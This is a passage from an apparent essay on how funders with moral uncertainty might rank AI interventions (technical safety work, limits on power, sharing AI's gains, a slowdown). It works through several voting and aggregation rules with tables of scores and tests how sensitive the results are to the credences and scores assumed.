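The utilitarian here cares about the far future and accepts part of Forethought's argument, so limits on power score fairly high. The prioritarian counts only people who will exist whatever the funder does. If she also added up the well-being of a very large future population, without a critical level, technical work would dominate her row too.

The next table compares two funders. The first has 90% credence in the utilitarian view and 10% in the prioritarian one. The second has 40% in the utilitarian view and 20% in each of the others. The numbers in brackets are the totals for A, B and C. Borda voting here gives an option one point for each option ranked below it.

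| Rule | First funder | Second funder |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | A (92.0, 56.2, 4.3) | A (44.8, 31.0, 8.6) |
| Normalisation by range | A (0.90, 0.57, 0.10) | B (0.40, 0.56, 0.53) |
| Borda voting | A (1.8, 1.0, 0.2) | B (0.8, 1.2, 1.0) |
| Ranked-choice voting | A | C |
| Proportional shares | 90% A, 10% C | 40% A, 20% B, 40% C |

The first funder chooses technical work under every rule that picks one winner. For the second funder, each of the three interventions wins under at least one rule. Limits on power come first under normalisation and Borda voting because no view ranks them last. But because only the structural view ranks them first, ranked-choice voting eliminates them in the first round. If the second funder divides its money in proportional shares, sharing gets 40% because the prioritarian and care views both prefer it.

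Technical work still has the highest expected choiceworthiness for the second funder, even though the three views that make up 60% of her credence all rank it last. The gap between the best and worst options is 98 points on the utilitarian view and at most eight on any other. Including the neglected views therefore does not change which option wins under this rule, at least as long as a point counts the same on every view.

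To see how much credence it takes to change the result, give the utilitarian view any share and divide the rest equally among the other three. These are the approximate levels of utilitarian credence at which each option leads:

| Rule | C leads | B leads | A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation by range | Below 37% | 37% to 57% | Above 57% |
| Borda voting | Below 25% | 25% to 57% | Above 57% |
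| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Below 2% | 2% to 8% | Above 8% |

Utilitarians hold two thirds of the seats in Rethink Priorities' model of the effective altruism community. A funder with that much credence in utilitarianism would still choose technical work under all three rules after adding the neglected views to a screen and dividing the remaining third among them. In this example, adding those views changes the winner under normalisation or voting only when the funder's credence in utilitarianism is a good deal lower.

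### What depends on the scores

Small changes can reverse the closer results. If limits on power scored 21 instead of 22 under the prioritarian view, the second funder's normalised total for them would fall from 0.56 to 0.52, and sharing would win with 0.53. Limits on power would still win under Borda voting, because the order of the options under each view would stay the same.

The result under expected choiceworthiness depends on the exchange rate between views. If a structural point were worth about ten utilitarian points, limits on power would move above technical work in the second funder's ranking. She cannot learn from evidence about AI whether that rate is right.

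The utilitarian score for limits on power matters even more, and it could change for reasons unrelated to the neglected views. A longtermist who fully accepted Forethought's argument might score limits on power at 110 instead of 60. They would then rank first for the first funder too, with 101.2 against 92 for technical work under expected choiceworthiness. That funder would be moving money towards a cause that relational egalitarians also favour, but because of an argument about the far future.

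The slowdown shows how much can depend on a single uncertain fact. Add it as a fourth option, with 80 on the utilitarian view and 7 on the structural view. If AI's gains would soon reach the poor, suppose it scores −25 on the prioritarian view and −2 on care. If they wouldn't, suppose it scores 24 and 5. Normalisation by range gives the second funder these totals:

| | Gains reach the poor | Gains don't reach the poor |
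|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Limits on power | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Sharing gains | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Slowdown | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The slowdown moves from last place to first without any change in moral views or credences. Technical work ranks first by expected choiceworthiness in both cases.

No published study appears to have re-ranked these AI interventions on prioritarian, structural and care views. Saeri and colleagues rank AI risks on a single scale of severity, so they can't show how the order changes with the moral view. The nearest exercise is the guide to the Cross-Cause Fund's model by Rethink Priorities, but it ranks whole funds, and none of the worldviews in its examples is prioritarian, structural or care-based.

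One of those examples does show the same dominance by large numbers. It involves allocating $10 million with 20% credence in a longtermist worldview and 80% in one that is skeptical of very optimistic estimates. Under expected choiceworthiness, all the money goes to a biosecurity fund, the best option on the longtermist worldview. If the money is instead divided in proportion to credence and each share is spent on that worldview's best option, the biosecurity fund gets $2 million and GiveWell gets $8 million.
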